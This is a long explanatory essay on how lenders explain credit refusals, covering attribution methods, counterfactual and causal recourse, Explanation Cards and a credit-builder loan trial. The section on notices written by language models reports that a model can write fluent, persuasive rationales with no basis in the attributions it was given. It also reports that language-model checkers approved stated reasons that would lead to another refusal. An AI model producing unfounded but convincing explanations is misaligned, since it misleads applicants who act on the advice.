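More income would not be better for the first of these applicants, though nearly everyone would guess that it would. Fewer than 7% of the SHAP and LIME lists contained even one feature that could change the decision on its own, would do so at every value beyond some threshold, and had to move in the expected direction.

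A lender can prevent some of this when it builds the model. Nair and colleagues used a neural network constrained so that its predictions could move in only one direction as a feature increased. Under such a constraint, earning more could never count against an applicant. But the constraint would not help applicants who have no way to change the model's prediction.

### Scoring features by whether changing them works

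Cheon and colleagues propose choosing reasons by a responsiveness score. For one feature and one refused applicant, it is the share of the possible changes to that feature that would lead to approval:

responsiveness = (reachable values that get approval) ÷ (all reachable values)

In their small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve this person with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans would work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor would always work, so that scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. A notice based on these scores would list the guarantor first, then the number of loans, and leave out age.

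To calculate the scores, the lender enters each possible value of a feature into its model and records the decision. This works with any model. By design, changing any one feature on the resulting list can be enough to change the decision. The method also identifies people for whom no single change would be enough.

But the score depends heavily on which changes the lender considers possible. Suppose the applicant with 55 points could have any whole number of thousands in savings up to $20,000. There are 20 such amounts besides the present $5,000, and the eight from $13,000 upward would get the applicant the loan, for a score of 0.4. If the lender sets the limit at $100,000, the score rises to 0.88, although the applicant's savings have not changed. Years at the address can only increase, and 17 of the 19 possible values up to 20 years would get the applicant the loan, for a score of 0.89.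 So if the lender counts waiting as a change, length of residence comes first again.

This happens because the score treats every possible change as equally likely, but people don't choose their savings at random. Cheon and colleagues suggest weighting changes by how hard they are to make, but the lender would have to know what is hard for each applicant. They also acknowledge that people may face obstacles the lender doesn't know about, so a high score doesn't guarantee that an applicant can act on it.

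The score measures the effect of changing one feature at a time, along with automatic side effects such as getting older while an account ages. It therefore leaves out the 36.8% of refused applicants in FICO's data who needed to change several features together. It also measures only whether a change leads to acceptance, so savings count as responsive even if the applicant has to borrow the money.

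Using responsiveness scores alone also poses a legal problem. Cheon and colleagues propose withholding explanations from people with fixed predictions and notifying developers or regulators instead. US lenders can't do this, because they must disclose every principal reason, including those that nobody can change. Withholding explanations could also be unkind, since the 65-year-old in the invented example has no recourse but would still want to know that age had counted. A lender could give the principal reasons first, then list the features the person could change to get a better outcome, or state that there are none.

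### Why no attribution method can always give good advice

Better software would not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP is. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the baseline average. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

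Suppose two lenders score people on savings alone. Both give 10 points to someone with $5,000, and at both the average applicant gets 20. A complete method, whose attributions must add up to the difference between those scores, attributes −10 to savings in each case because savings is the only feature. At the first lender, every extra $1,000 adds two points, while at the second, the score drops as savings increase from $5,000 to $8,000 and rises after that. The attributions are identical even though another $1,000 would raise the person's score at the first lender and lower it at the second.

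Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen for any person and any feature, once the available models are flexible enough, as moderately complex neural networks are. Imagine a test that uses only a feature's attribution to decide whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the score. Its specificity is the share of "raise" cases it is sure to get right, and its sensitivity is the same for "lower" cases. For complete and linear methods:

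specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin achieves ½ on each, so no such test can guarantee to beat it.

This is a result about the worst case, and a lender's actual model might be better behaved. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approval, and checked whether SHAP showed which way to move a feature. It was close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data like those that lenders use. (LIME did worse than SHAP on FICO's data in the study by Cheon and colleagues, but that was a harder test, of whether a feasible change would reverse the decision.)

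The theorem doesn't apply to linear models. Under the simple scoring rule, the applicant loses 25 points for being five years below average, so each year must be worth five points. SHAP did badly with logistic regression on FICO's data because it doesn't account for what people can change or how far they are from the pass mark. The theorem can't be the reason, since logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale.

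SHAP can mislead even when the model is linear. If the applicant earned exactly the average of $45,000, SHAP would give income a score of zero. But the applicant would have 60 points, and a $10,000 raise would be enough to get the loan.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that there is a different conflict between two things people might want from attributions. For some models, no method can always point toward a change that works, when one is within reach, and also give similar applicants similar attributions.

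In the simplest case, a score is lowest in the middle of a feature's range and rises on both sides. To raise their scores, people well below the middle should move down, and people well above it should move up. If the attribution changes smoothly from "down" to "up," it must pass through zero. Someone at that point could succeed by moving in either direction, but the zero suggests that neither would work. The attribution can avoid zero only by jumping suddenly, which gives two nearly identical applicants opposite advice.

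This conflict seems less serious for applicants than the first. Fokkema and colleagues would rather give up smoothness than useful advice, and they suggest offering people several options at once. The two applicants in the middle could then both learn that they can move in either direction.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. An applicant usually can't do this, but a lender can, for example by computing responsiveness scores.

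### The case for attributions

Lenders can reply that attributions were never meant as advice. US law requires the reasons for a decision, and a method that identifies what lowered the score serves that purpose even if the applicant can't change any of it. On this view, the 77.3% reflects FICO's data and the model, and the SHAP results are accurate for both. Attributions can also reveal that a model relies on something it shouldn't, which a list of helpful changes might hide.

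This is a fair defence of using attributions in notices, but it assumes one correct account of what counted. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show how much the lender has to decide for itself. They examined the Wells Fargo method, for which the bank later filed a patent application. In their example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5.

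Shapley's rule splits the joint effect equally between credit history and credit use. Whichever the lender switches second gets all 4, and each comes second in half the orders, so each gets an average of 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names delinquency and inquiries. But correcting credit use alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the named features. If the bureau had recorded credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

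Ranking features by how much changing each one alone would help is no better as a general rule. If a model applies a penalty when *either* of two features is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place. Both features would then seem unimportant, even though fixing them together would remove the whole penalty.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to treat such joint effects. They see stronger grounds for choosing a reference applicant close to the pass mark, since the notice has to explain why this person did not qualify. Nair and colleagues instead used a favourable profile in their illustration, set at the 75th percentile of each feature. An applicant compared with that profile may learn how they differ from excellent borrowers, even though they only needed to be an adequate borrower to qualify.

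The same uncertainty affects tests of explanation tools. One common test checks whether the named features alone are enough to produce the model's decision. Another checks how much the model's support for the decision falls when those features are removed. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They also note that FinRegLab, a research organisation, judged the reasons by still other criteria when it tested tools for writing adverse action notices in 2023. A lender that says its tool passed a test should therefore specify which one. The removal test is more relevant to an applicant who wants to know what to change, though it still allows removals that no person could carry out.

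### Notices written by language models

Some developers now have a language model write the explanation from feature attributions. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reproduces a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote this way about a case in the German Credit data, and rates it as fully faithful to the SHAP values. According to the letter, the main problem was that the applicant had asked for 48 months to repay, when approved applicants averaged around 18.

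Telling an applicant that the requested loan was longer than the 18-month average among approved applicants is much more informative than saying only "length of loan," which would probably satisfy US law. It shows which way to change the length, and the applicant can do so at once. But the average doesn't show whether 36 months would have been short enough. Borrowing the same amount over 18 months would also more than double the monthly payment, which might well make the applicant more likely to default.

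*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a language model can write a fluent, convincing rationale that has no basis in the feature attributions it was given, and that readers may find this rationale more persuasive than the correct one.

Even a true, well-written explanation can fail to help the person who acts on it. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, tested 20 language models on refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets over the $100,000 limit and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone ruled them out. Gemma 4 correctly explained that their assets were too high, but if the family had spent the money and reapplied, the housing authority would still have refused them because of the home.

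When several rules applied, 37% of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason did not mention enough for the person to succeed by changing only what they mentioned. For the best commercial models, by contrast, 92% to 99% of explanations mentioned enough for some change to work, although they did not always make clear what the change was.

These were strict rules, not credit scores. Under a points system, a strong feature can make up for a weak one, so a single reason is more likely to be enough. But lenders also use strict rules, such as automatic refusal after a bankruptcy, and an applicant who fails two of them is in the same position as the family.

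Arunkumar V also had language models check the explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the models approved nearly all of them, including those that would have led to another refusal. A strong model did find the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A lender can check even more directly by entering the suggested change into its own scoring model before sending the letter.

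## Do counterfactual explanations say what to change?

A lender can search for a change that would reverse the decision and report that change, instead of naming features and leaving the applicant to work out how to use them. This is called a counterfactual explanation. The applicant with 55 points might read, "If your savings had been $12,500 instead of $5,000, we would have approved the loan."

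Shmueli and colleagues trace counterfactual explanations to a 2014 paper by Martens and Provost on software that flags websites as adult content. Martens and Provost explained a flag by listing the words whose removal would have made the software pass the site. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended the idea to records about people. In their example, someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have got it on £45,000. They wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time, without companies having to explain how their models work. The European Court of Justice later suggested something similar.

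### Searching for the nearest record that passes

Many changes would reverse a typical refusal, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest. They start from the person's real record, x, and search through invented records, x′, for one that gets the desired score, y′, and is as close to the real one as possible. The search minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's score and d is a measure of distance. The first part penalises records that miss the desired score, and the second penalises records that differ a lot from the person's own. The number λ sets how much a miss matters. Wachter and colleagues keep raising it until the search finds a record with nearly the right score.

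With the simple scoring rule, arithmetic is enough to find three single changes, each of which would get the applicant the loan. Which change is nearest depends entirely on how the lender measures distance.

| Change that would pass | Standard deviation among applicants | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| $7,500 more savings | $5,000 | 1.5 |
| $15,000 more income | $20,000 | 0.75 |
| 3 more years at the address | 5 years | 0.6 |

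In dollars, the savings target is closer than the income target, and the address can't be compared with either. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ, puts all three on one scale. The address is then the closest and savings the farthest. The savings target looks distant because applicants' savings vary little, and that variation doesn't show how hard it would be for this applicant to save.

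Wachter and colleagues recommend a similar scale:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for feature *k* and the median of those values. A few very rich applicants affect it less than they affect the standard deviation. Adding up the differences without squaring them, as this formula does, tends to produce explanations that change only a few features. If the lender measured each change in standard deviations and added up the changes, the nearest record would differ from the applicant's only in time at the address. If the lender squared the changes first, the nearest record would have about $5,300 more income, $670 more savings and 20 more months at the address. That mixture may be closer to how people's lives change, but it is harder to remember and plan for.

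Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had a previous grade average of 2.7 and an entrance exam score of 18.3. When they used squared distances without rescaling, they found that the model would have predicted an average first-year grade if the student had a previous grade average of 8.4 and an exam score of 20.6, but US grade averages normally stop at about 4. With their recommended distance, the student needed an exam score of 34.9 with the same previous grades.

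Rescaling removes absurd results like this one, but Barocas and colleagues argue that it is still somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's point of view. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders could recommend different changes to the same person. Barocas and colleagues think it would be more sensible to measure how much money, effort or time a change would take the applicant.

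How hard a change is to make differs from person to person and depends on parts of life unrelated to the loan. A higher income pays for many other things, so an applicant might reasonably pursue it even if another change would get the loan sooner. To take this into account, the lender would have to learn about the applicant's health, family and plans, which Barocas and colleagues consider a serious threat to privacy.

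### Ruling out impossible changes

For some black students in the law school data, the search produced the explanation that they would have received an average prediction if they had scored higher on the exam and been white. This is important evidence about the model, but the students can't use it as advice because they can't change their race.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search only among changes that a person could make. For a person with record x, they look for the action *a* that solves:

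minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The set of feasible actions, A(x), can rule out changes in age, let education only increase, and require a whole number of credit cards. For models that add up weighted features, such as logistic regression, the software either finds the easiest feasible action or proves that none exists. It also evaluates changes to several features at once, which the responsiveness scores of Cheon and colleagues leave out.

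Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change by how far a person would have to move in the ranking of the population. Under their formula for choosing advice, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as six to seven times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th. This is still a guess based on other people's records, but it is more plausible than measuring difficulty in dollars or standard deviations.

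The results depend on what goes into A(x). In a test on the Give Me Some Credit data, Ustun and colleagues treated every feature as changeable except age and number of dependants. The changes their software listed for a typical 28-year-old included removing a past late payment and *adding* a payment that was 60 to 89 days late. Nobody can honestly erase a past late payment, and telling someone to pay late would be terrible advice. The model had evidently learned to count such late payments in a person's favour, and no constraint stopped the software from listing one as a change.

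A lender can use the same search to check whether its model would leave people with no way to be approved, before it refuses anyone. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues trained several models that predicted default about equally well. Everyone had a way to be approved under some of the models, but under others some people had none. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had *ever* defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one for recent defaults, which can change as time passes.

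### What the applicant gains and has to assume

Unlike a list of reasons, a counterfactual explanation gives the direction and size of a change that would have led to approval, so an applicant who is due a pay rise can judge whether it is worth applying again.

To use the explanation as a plan, though, the applicant has to assume that everything else will stay the same. Wachter and colleagues include this assumption in their definition, which changes some features and holds the others constant. If the applicant saves $250 a month, reaching $12,500 would take 30 months. The alternative, three more years at the address, would take 36. But time at the address also increases while the applicant saves, so the applicant would pass after only 20 months, with $5,000 more in savings and one more completed year. The explanation therefore makes the task look harder than it is, though it would make the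 task look too easy if the applicant took the job in another city.

People also tend to assume that exceeding the target would work. Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed five or more. An applicant who aims for the lower end of that range but waits too long to reapply would be refused again. They thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would reward someone for earning less, but one of the models that Cheon and colleagues trained did so for some applicants.

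Finally, the applicant assumes that the lender will use the same model next time. Lenders regularly retrain their models, for example after a recession, and may also change the pass mark. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) examines how several models can predict about equally well and still disagree about individuals. A new model might therefore reject someone who did everything the old one required, even if borrowers in general behaved as before.

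Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could keep using the old model for people who received an explanation based on it, or promise by contract to approve them if they meet the stated terms within a set period. Such a promise would help applicants much more than the explanation alone, but it would also oblige the lender to make loans it would otherwise reject based on its latest evidence. Lenders would therefore probably want short deadlines and a condition that nothing else in the applicant's file had got worse.

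### Explanation Cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that lenders state which of these assumptions hold. Its example is a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her to increase the balance to $14,000. She works out that if she earned $55,000, she could save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. By then her age and income would also have changed, and the bank's explanation did not cover those changes.

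Günther and colleagues define three properties that would make such a plan safer. In their notation, x₀ is the applicant's record, x_C is the counterfactual record and t is the pass mark:

- **Monotonicity.** The applicant can go past the target. Raising the feature by any further amount still leads to approval. In symbols, f(x + λeⱼ) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where eⱼ means one unit of feature *j*.
- **Stability of the counterfactual.** The other features can change somewhat. There is a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each feature, with x_C between them, and the model approves every record within those limits.
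- **Stability around the input.** The same change works for similar people. There are limits around x₀ within which the model refuses everyone now but would approve all of them after the change from x₀ to x_C.

They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability gives no reliable information about how a sufficiently flexible model treats other records. The model could approve that record and treat any others someone tests in any way. Monotonicity alone isn't enough either, because it may guarantee only what happens when one feature rises and every other stays the same.

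An Explanation Card puts these properties into plain language. Günther and colleagues wrote one for a decision tree trained on German credit data from the days of the Deutschmark. The card advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and put 100 marks in it, then sets out the conditions:

- The advice holds as long as the savings stay above 100 marks and the applicant doesn't open a checking account.
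- Housing and other credits make no difference.
- A change in job or in the number of dependants might lead to another refusal.
- People under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings would get the same advice.

The warning about the checking account could easily save someone a second refusal, because a person who goes to a bank to open a savings account may well open a checking account on the same visit. Neither a US notice nor an ordinary counterfactual explanation would have included this warning. On another card, for a model that predicts income, the advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week, but it holds only if the person doesn't go on to a higher degree.

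For the applicant with 55 points, a card would show a weakness in the advice to save $7,500. Saving that amount would give the applicant exactly 70 points, so even a small fall in income would mean another refusal. The nearest counterfactual tends to have this problem because the search stops as soon as the record passes. The lender could instead suggest saving $10,000, which would bring the total to 75 points. It could then tell the applicant that the advice holds as long as they have at least $13,750 in savings, $37,500 in income and one year at the address. Ustun and colleagues also recommend either a margin for unexpected changes or a list of the other features that must not change.

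The conditions are easy to extract from a decision tree, which divides people by simple cut-offs, but harder to extract from other models. For some applicants, the limits may be so narrow that the advice is almost useless, though they would at least learn this from the card. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand the cards or make better plans with them. The cards also describe only the lender's current model, so the advice may no longer hold if the lender retrains the model before the applicant returns.

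### Who picks the counterfactual?

A lender that can choose among many true explanations may not choose the one that best serves the applicant. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) points out that this choice can be harmless when both sides want the same thing, but that otherwise the lender has an incentive to serve its own interests. For example, a bank might recommend opening a savings account over an equally effective change that earns it nothing. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with interest rates, where an applicant might learn how to qualify for an expensive loan, the most profitable for the lender, without realising that a different change would have led to a cheaper one.

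Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call an explanation cherry-picked if it is not the best available under the lender's own ranking. In one example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 would have got a loan if she had earned €3,000 more and been a man. She would also have got it if she had earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and been a year older. If the lender prefers to change as few features as possible, it should give her the first explanation. But after seeing both, it could claim to rank explanations by a standard distance measure, which places the second slightly nearer to her actual details (1.025 against 1.044), and so avoid mentioning her sex.

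An outsider would struggle to detect this. Hinns and colleagues simulated a company that claimed to change the fewest features but secretly avoided explanations involving sex, marital status or family relationships. An auditor who checked the first ten cases would have found nothing wrong, but eight of the first hundred revealed the deception. Their search program also relies on chance, and in 25 of 100 paired comparisons the explanations changed *fewer* features on average when the company was secretly avoiding some of them. Hinns and colleagues therefore put more trust in setting the procedure in advance than in detecting abuse later.

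The obvious response is to offer several explanations. Wachter and colleagues recommend a varied set, and Ustun and colleagues propose adding a list, which they call a flipset, to adverse action notices. Each item is a separate way to get approved. In an invented example, the person could cut their credit cards from five to three, reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings and a retirement account. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, would also let people test a limited number of their own alternatives on the model. They focus mainly on contesting decisions, but someone planning to reapply could use such tests to see whether accepting a job offer or moving would change the result.

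A longer list helps because applicants usually know better than the lender what they can manage, but it doesn't guarantee good options. For one woman in the German Credit data, the flipset that Ustun and colleagues computed included borrowing $912 instead of $7,432, repaying it in seven months instead of 36, and getting a telephone. She would then have had a loan, but probably one too small for what she needed.

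Lenders also have a reason to resist, because Barocas and colleagues warn that people who see enough explanations can reconstruct the model. With the simple scoring rule, three explanations are enough. An applicant who learns that $7,500 in savings, $15,000 in income and three years at the address would each be sufficient, and who knows that the lender just adds up points, can predict its decision about anyone. Complex models are harder to copy, and Wachter and colleagues think a limited number of explanations would reveal little. A lender could reasonably offer each applicant a few options and still refuse unlimited queries.

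### True of the model, silent about repayment

Even an honest, stable counterfactual explanation describes only what the model would decide. Wachter and colleagues make this point by comparing a model to someone who trusts people for being Capricorns. It could be true that this person would have trusted you if you had been born in January, even though birthdays have no effect on honesty.

In one of their own demonstrations, a model predicts women's risk of diabetes from features such as age, weight and blood tests. One explanation gives the insulin level at which a woman's predicted risk would have been 0.51. Changing her insulin level would change the model's prediction, but it might not change her actual risk. Shmueli and colleagues give the example of a job applicant who would have got an interview if their CV had included Python, a programming language. That explanation is equally true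 whether the applicant learns to program or just adds the word.

Wachter and colleagues chose not to include causes because, they argue, an accurate causal model would be very hard to build and explain to the public, and counterfactuals can be useful without one. They concede that doctors deciding how to treat a patient might need a causal model. Their defence is fair when the person only wants to get the loan. But a counterfactual without causes doesn't help someone who also wants to know whether they will be able to repay, and the salary experiments suggest that many readers will think it answers that question.

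In the example of the 1,000 borrowers, where long residence has no effect on repayment, a lender could truthfully tell each of the 500 short-term residents that it would have approved them if they had lived at their address longer. If they all waited and reapplied, the lender would approve all 500, and 105 of them would still default.

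## What would advice based on causes require?

Advice about a new job or a raise depends on how that change would affect the rest of the applicant's record. Researchers represent these effects with a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature results from its causes. Most of their work is about how applicants can get accepted. To predict whether an action would also make someone more likely to repay, a lender would need an equation for repayment.

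### Working out what an action would do

In a structural causal model, each feature has an equation of this form:

feature = g(its direct causes, U)

U stands for everything that affects the feature but is missing from the data. A causal graph shows the same model as arrows from causes to effects, without the equations.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine someone with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the bank balance and requires a total of $225,000, so this person is $25,000 short. If nothing else changed, they would need either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank. But people in this example save 30% of their salaries, so the bank balance is 0.3 × salary + U. The lender can work out the effect of a $10,000 raise in three steps:

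1. Infer the unobserved factors. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so U accounts for the other $2,500 in the bank.
2. Apply the action. Set the salary to $85,000.
3. Recompute the rest. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, which is just enough.

A $10,000 raise would therefore do, although a counterfactual explanation that changed only the salary would have asked for $25,000. Karimi and colleagues propose that lenders look for the cheapest set of actions instead of the nearest record that passes:

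minimise cost(A; x), subject to f(x_A) = approval and A being feasible

Here x is the person's record, A is a set of actions, and x_A is the record that the three steps produce. Only the actions count towards the cost, so the extra $3,000 in the bank adds nothing to it. The researchers divide each change by the range of that feature, which gives the raise about half the cost of putting another $5,000 in the bank. That comparison might not hold for someone whose employer has frozen pay. The example also ignores the time it would take to save the $3,000.

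The researchers also tried the method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the closest record that the model would approve was the same as his except that he was 38. The set of actions that took the least effort was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the researchers' measure, this took 42% less effort than waiting six years. But they had estimated the equations by fitting straight lines to the data, so following this advice would get him the loan only if those lines described real effects.

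Side effects can also make a goal harder to reach. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) describe a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least a fixed amount. Suppose an applicant is $500 a month short and spends half of every extra dollar. They need a raise of $1,000 a month, twice what they would need if their spending stayed the same. Someone who spends every extra dollar can't qualify through a raise.

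The lender must also decide whether an action replaces an equation or adds to its result. A person who borrows from their family normally keeps saving part of their salary, so the borrowed money is added to the amount the savings equation gives.

### The job in another city and the raise at home

For the applicant with 55 points, suppose that savings after a year equal savings now, plus a quarter of any increase in annual income, plus U. The applicant's income and savings did not change last year, so the lender infers that U was zero and assumes it will stay zero. Years at the address go up by one if the applicant stays and return to zero if the applicant moves.

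The table compares a job in another city that pays $15,000 more with a $6,700 raise from the present employer.

| Points | Today | New job, on arrival | New job, after a year | Raise at home, after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 55 | 55 | 46.7 |
| Years at address | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Savings | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 13.35 |
| Total | 55 | 65 | 77.5 | 70.05 |

As in the earlier example, taking the new job and reapplying at once leads to another refusal. The smaller raise is enough because staying for a year adds five points. Each $1,000 of the raise adds one point through income and half a point through savings, so the remaining ten points require a raise of about $6,700.

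The new job may still be the better choice. After eight months in the new city, the applicant would have saved another $2,500 and reached 70 points, four months sooner than by staying at home. If the move cost $2,500, the two routes would take equally long.

These results depend on the savings equation. An applicant who stayed and saved none of the raise would need $10,000, while one who saved half would need $5,000. At 70.05 points, an unexpected $100 repair bill would be enough to cause another refusal.

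### Why lenders seldom know the equations

A lender might compare the savings of applicants with different incomes and estimate that people save a quarter of a raise. But steady work may be a hidden common cause, as in the example of the 1,000 borrowers, leading people both to earn more and to save more. If so, an applicant who gets a raise in an unsteady job will save less than the estimate predicts.

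Data may also fail to show which of two features affects the other. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, give the example of a mortgage lender that can't tell from its records whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The best advice depends on which is true. An applicant who made the easiest change that would work under one assumption would be refused if the other were true. An applicant who changed both savings and debt would get the mortgage in either case, with slightly more effort.

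Even a correct causal graph doesn't determine the equations that relate its variables. Plečko and colleagues show this with two models, which could describe a budgeting course. In both, scores average 0 without the course and 1 with it. The pass mark is 1, and one person who hasn't taken the course has a score of 0.5. In the first model, the course adds 1 to everybody's score, so this person would get 1.5 and pass. In the second, the course also reverses people's positions relative to the average, so this person would go from half a point above the old average to half a point below the new one, which is still 0.5, and fail.

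Both models produce the same spread of scores among people who take the course and among people who don't. Even a perfect randomised trial could not distinguish them, because it compares different people and cannot measure what the same person would have scored both with and without the course. A course that reversed everyone's position would be very strange, but people do respond differently to the same change, and an average can hide those differences.

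Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) use a similar pair of models in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*. They prove that if an action affects other features, a lender that doesn't know the true equations cannot in general guarantee that the action will work, whatever the amount or type of data it has. This result does not apply to actions that leave other features unchanged, and it does not rule out advice that is very likely to work.

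The three steps also assume that U will be the same the next time. Plečko and colleagues give the example of a student who skips the teaching assistants' office hours, scores 0 on an exam and needs 1 to pass. Attending would add exactly 1 to the score. If the student's ability, stress and sleep stayed the same, attending would guarantee a pass. If only ability stayed the same, and stress and sleep varied as they usually do, the chance of passing would be 50%. A student who retook the exam without attending would have a chance of about 29%. Attending is still good advice, but it is much less certain to work than the three steps imply.

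### Advice that will probably work

Since they can't offer a guarantee, Karimi and colleagues look for actions with a high chance of success. One of their methods averages over many possible equations that fit the data. It assumes that U simply adds to the effect of a feature's causes and follows a bell curve. It recommends an action only if

E[f(x_A)] ≥ 0.5 + γ × SD[f(x_A)]

E is the model's average score over the possible outcomes, SD is the standard deviation of those scores, and the lender approves scores of at least 0.5. A larger γ makes the advice more cautious, because the average score must exceed 0.5 by a wider margin when the action's effects are uncertain.

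The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of the action on people who match the applicant on every feature that the action can't change. This makes the advice less personal, but it may be more suitable if the applicant's circumstances are likely to change before they reapply.

The researchers tested both methods on simulated loan applications with seven features, including income, savings and education. They had written the equations, so they could check whether each recommendation would lead to approval. The table gives the results for a lender that used logistic regression. Cost is the size of the recommended change as a percentage of each feature's range.

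| How the method estimated effects | Recommendations that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of straight-line equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| One set of flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 |
| Average over many equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

The single sets of equations failed so often because they recommended the smallest change that seemed sufficient, so a small error could cause a refusal. The cautious methods recommended larger changes. These methods made less difference when the lender used a random forest, where more than 90% of the recommendations from the single sets of equations also worked.

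These are good results, but the researchers gave every method the correct causal graph and left out hidden common causes. A real lender would have neither advantage. Some newer methods assume more. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) takes the whole causal model as given and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

### Shapley values that account for causes

Knowledge of causes can also change the feature attributions that lenders use to choose reasons. Interventional SHAP credits income only with its direct effect on the score. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues propose a version that also counts indirect effects, such as that of income on savings. When the calculation switches income to the applicant's value, it also updates the expected savings. An asymmetric version uses only orders that switch causes before their effects.

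The applicant with 55 points earns $5,000 less than the average applicant. If every $1,000 of lost income reduces savings by $250, the lower income explains $1,250 of the gap in savings, or 2.5 points.

| | Interventional SHAP | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years at address | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| Savings | −10 | −8.75 | −7.5 |
| Income | −5 | −6.25 | −7.5 |

The asymmetric version moves all 2.5 points from savings to income. The ordinary causal version moves half of them, because it switches savings first in half the orders. Both explain more fully why the score is low, and correctly treat income as more important than it looked. But both still rank length of residence first, so they are no better as advice.

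Causal attributions can nevertheless make a prediction easier to understand. Heskes and colleagues compared an October day and a December day in Washington, DC. On both days, the temperature was about 13 degrees and a model predicted just over 6,000 bicycle rentals. SHAP values calculated without causal information attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. The causal values also gave weight to the season, since 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December.

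You can use these methods without a full set of equations if you know roughly which features come before others, and whether features that vary together affect each other or share a hidden cause. But the asymmetric version can be sensitive to mistakes. In one example, two features should get equal credit, but adding an arrow between them that represents no actual effect gives one of them all the credit.

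Like conditional SHAP, causal attributions can assign importance to a feature that the lender's model ignores, so a US lender could not safely copy them into an adverse action notice.

### A trial of credit-builder loans

A lender can learn what an action does without writing equations, by giving some people an easier chance to take it than others. The CFPB's *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020) describes such a trial. People take out credit-builder loans to improve their credit records, and they receive no money at the start. In the trial's version, the lender put $600 in a locked account and the borrower paid about $54 a month for a year. The lender released $50 to the borrower after each payment and reported the payments to the credit bureaus.

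The researchers recruited 1,531 members of a St Louis credit union who said they were interested in such a loan. They told a randomly chosen group to complete about an hour of online financial lessons before opening one. This put many people off, so 12% of that group opened a loan, compared with 30% of the group that could open one straight away.

On average, easier access to the loan made almost no difference to people's credit scores. But it raised scores by 8.9 points among people who started without debt and lowered them by 3.1 points among people who started with debt. It also made people without debt about a quarter more likely to have a score. (The CFPB's larger figure of 60 points is an estimate of how much more the loan helped borrowers without debt than borrowers with debt.) Of everyone who opened a loan, 39% paid late at least once.

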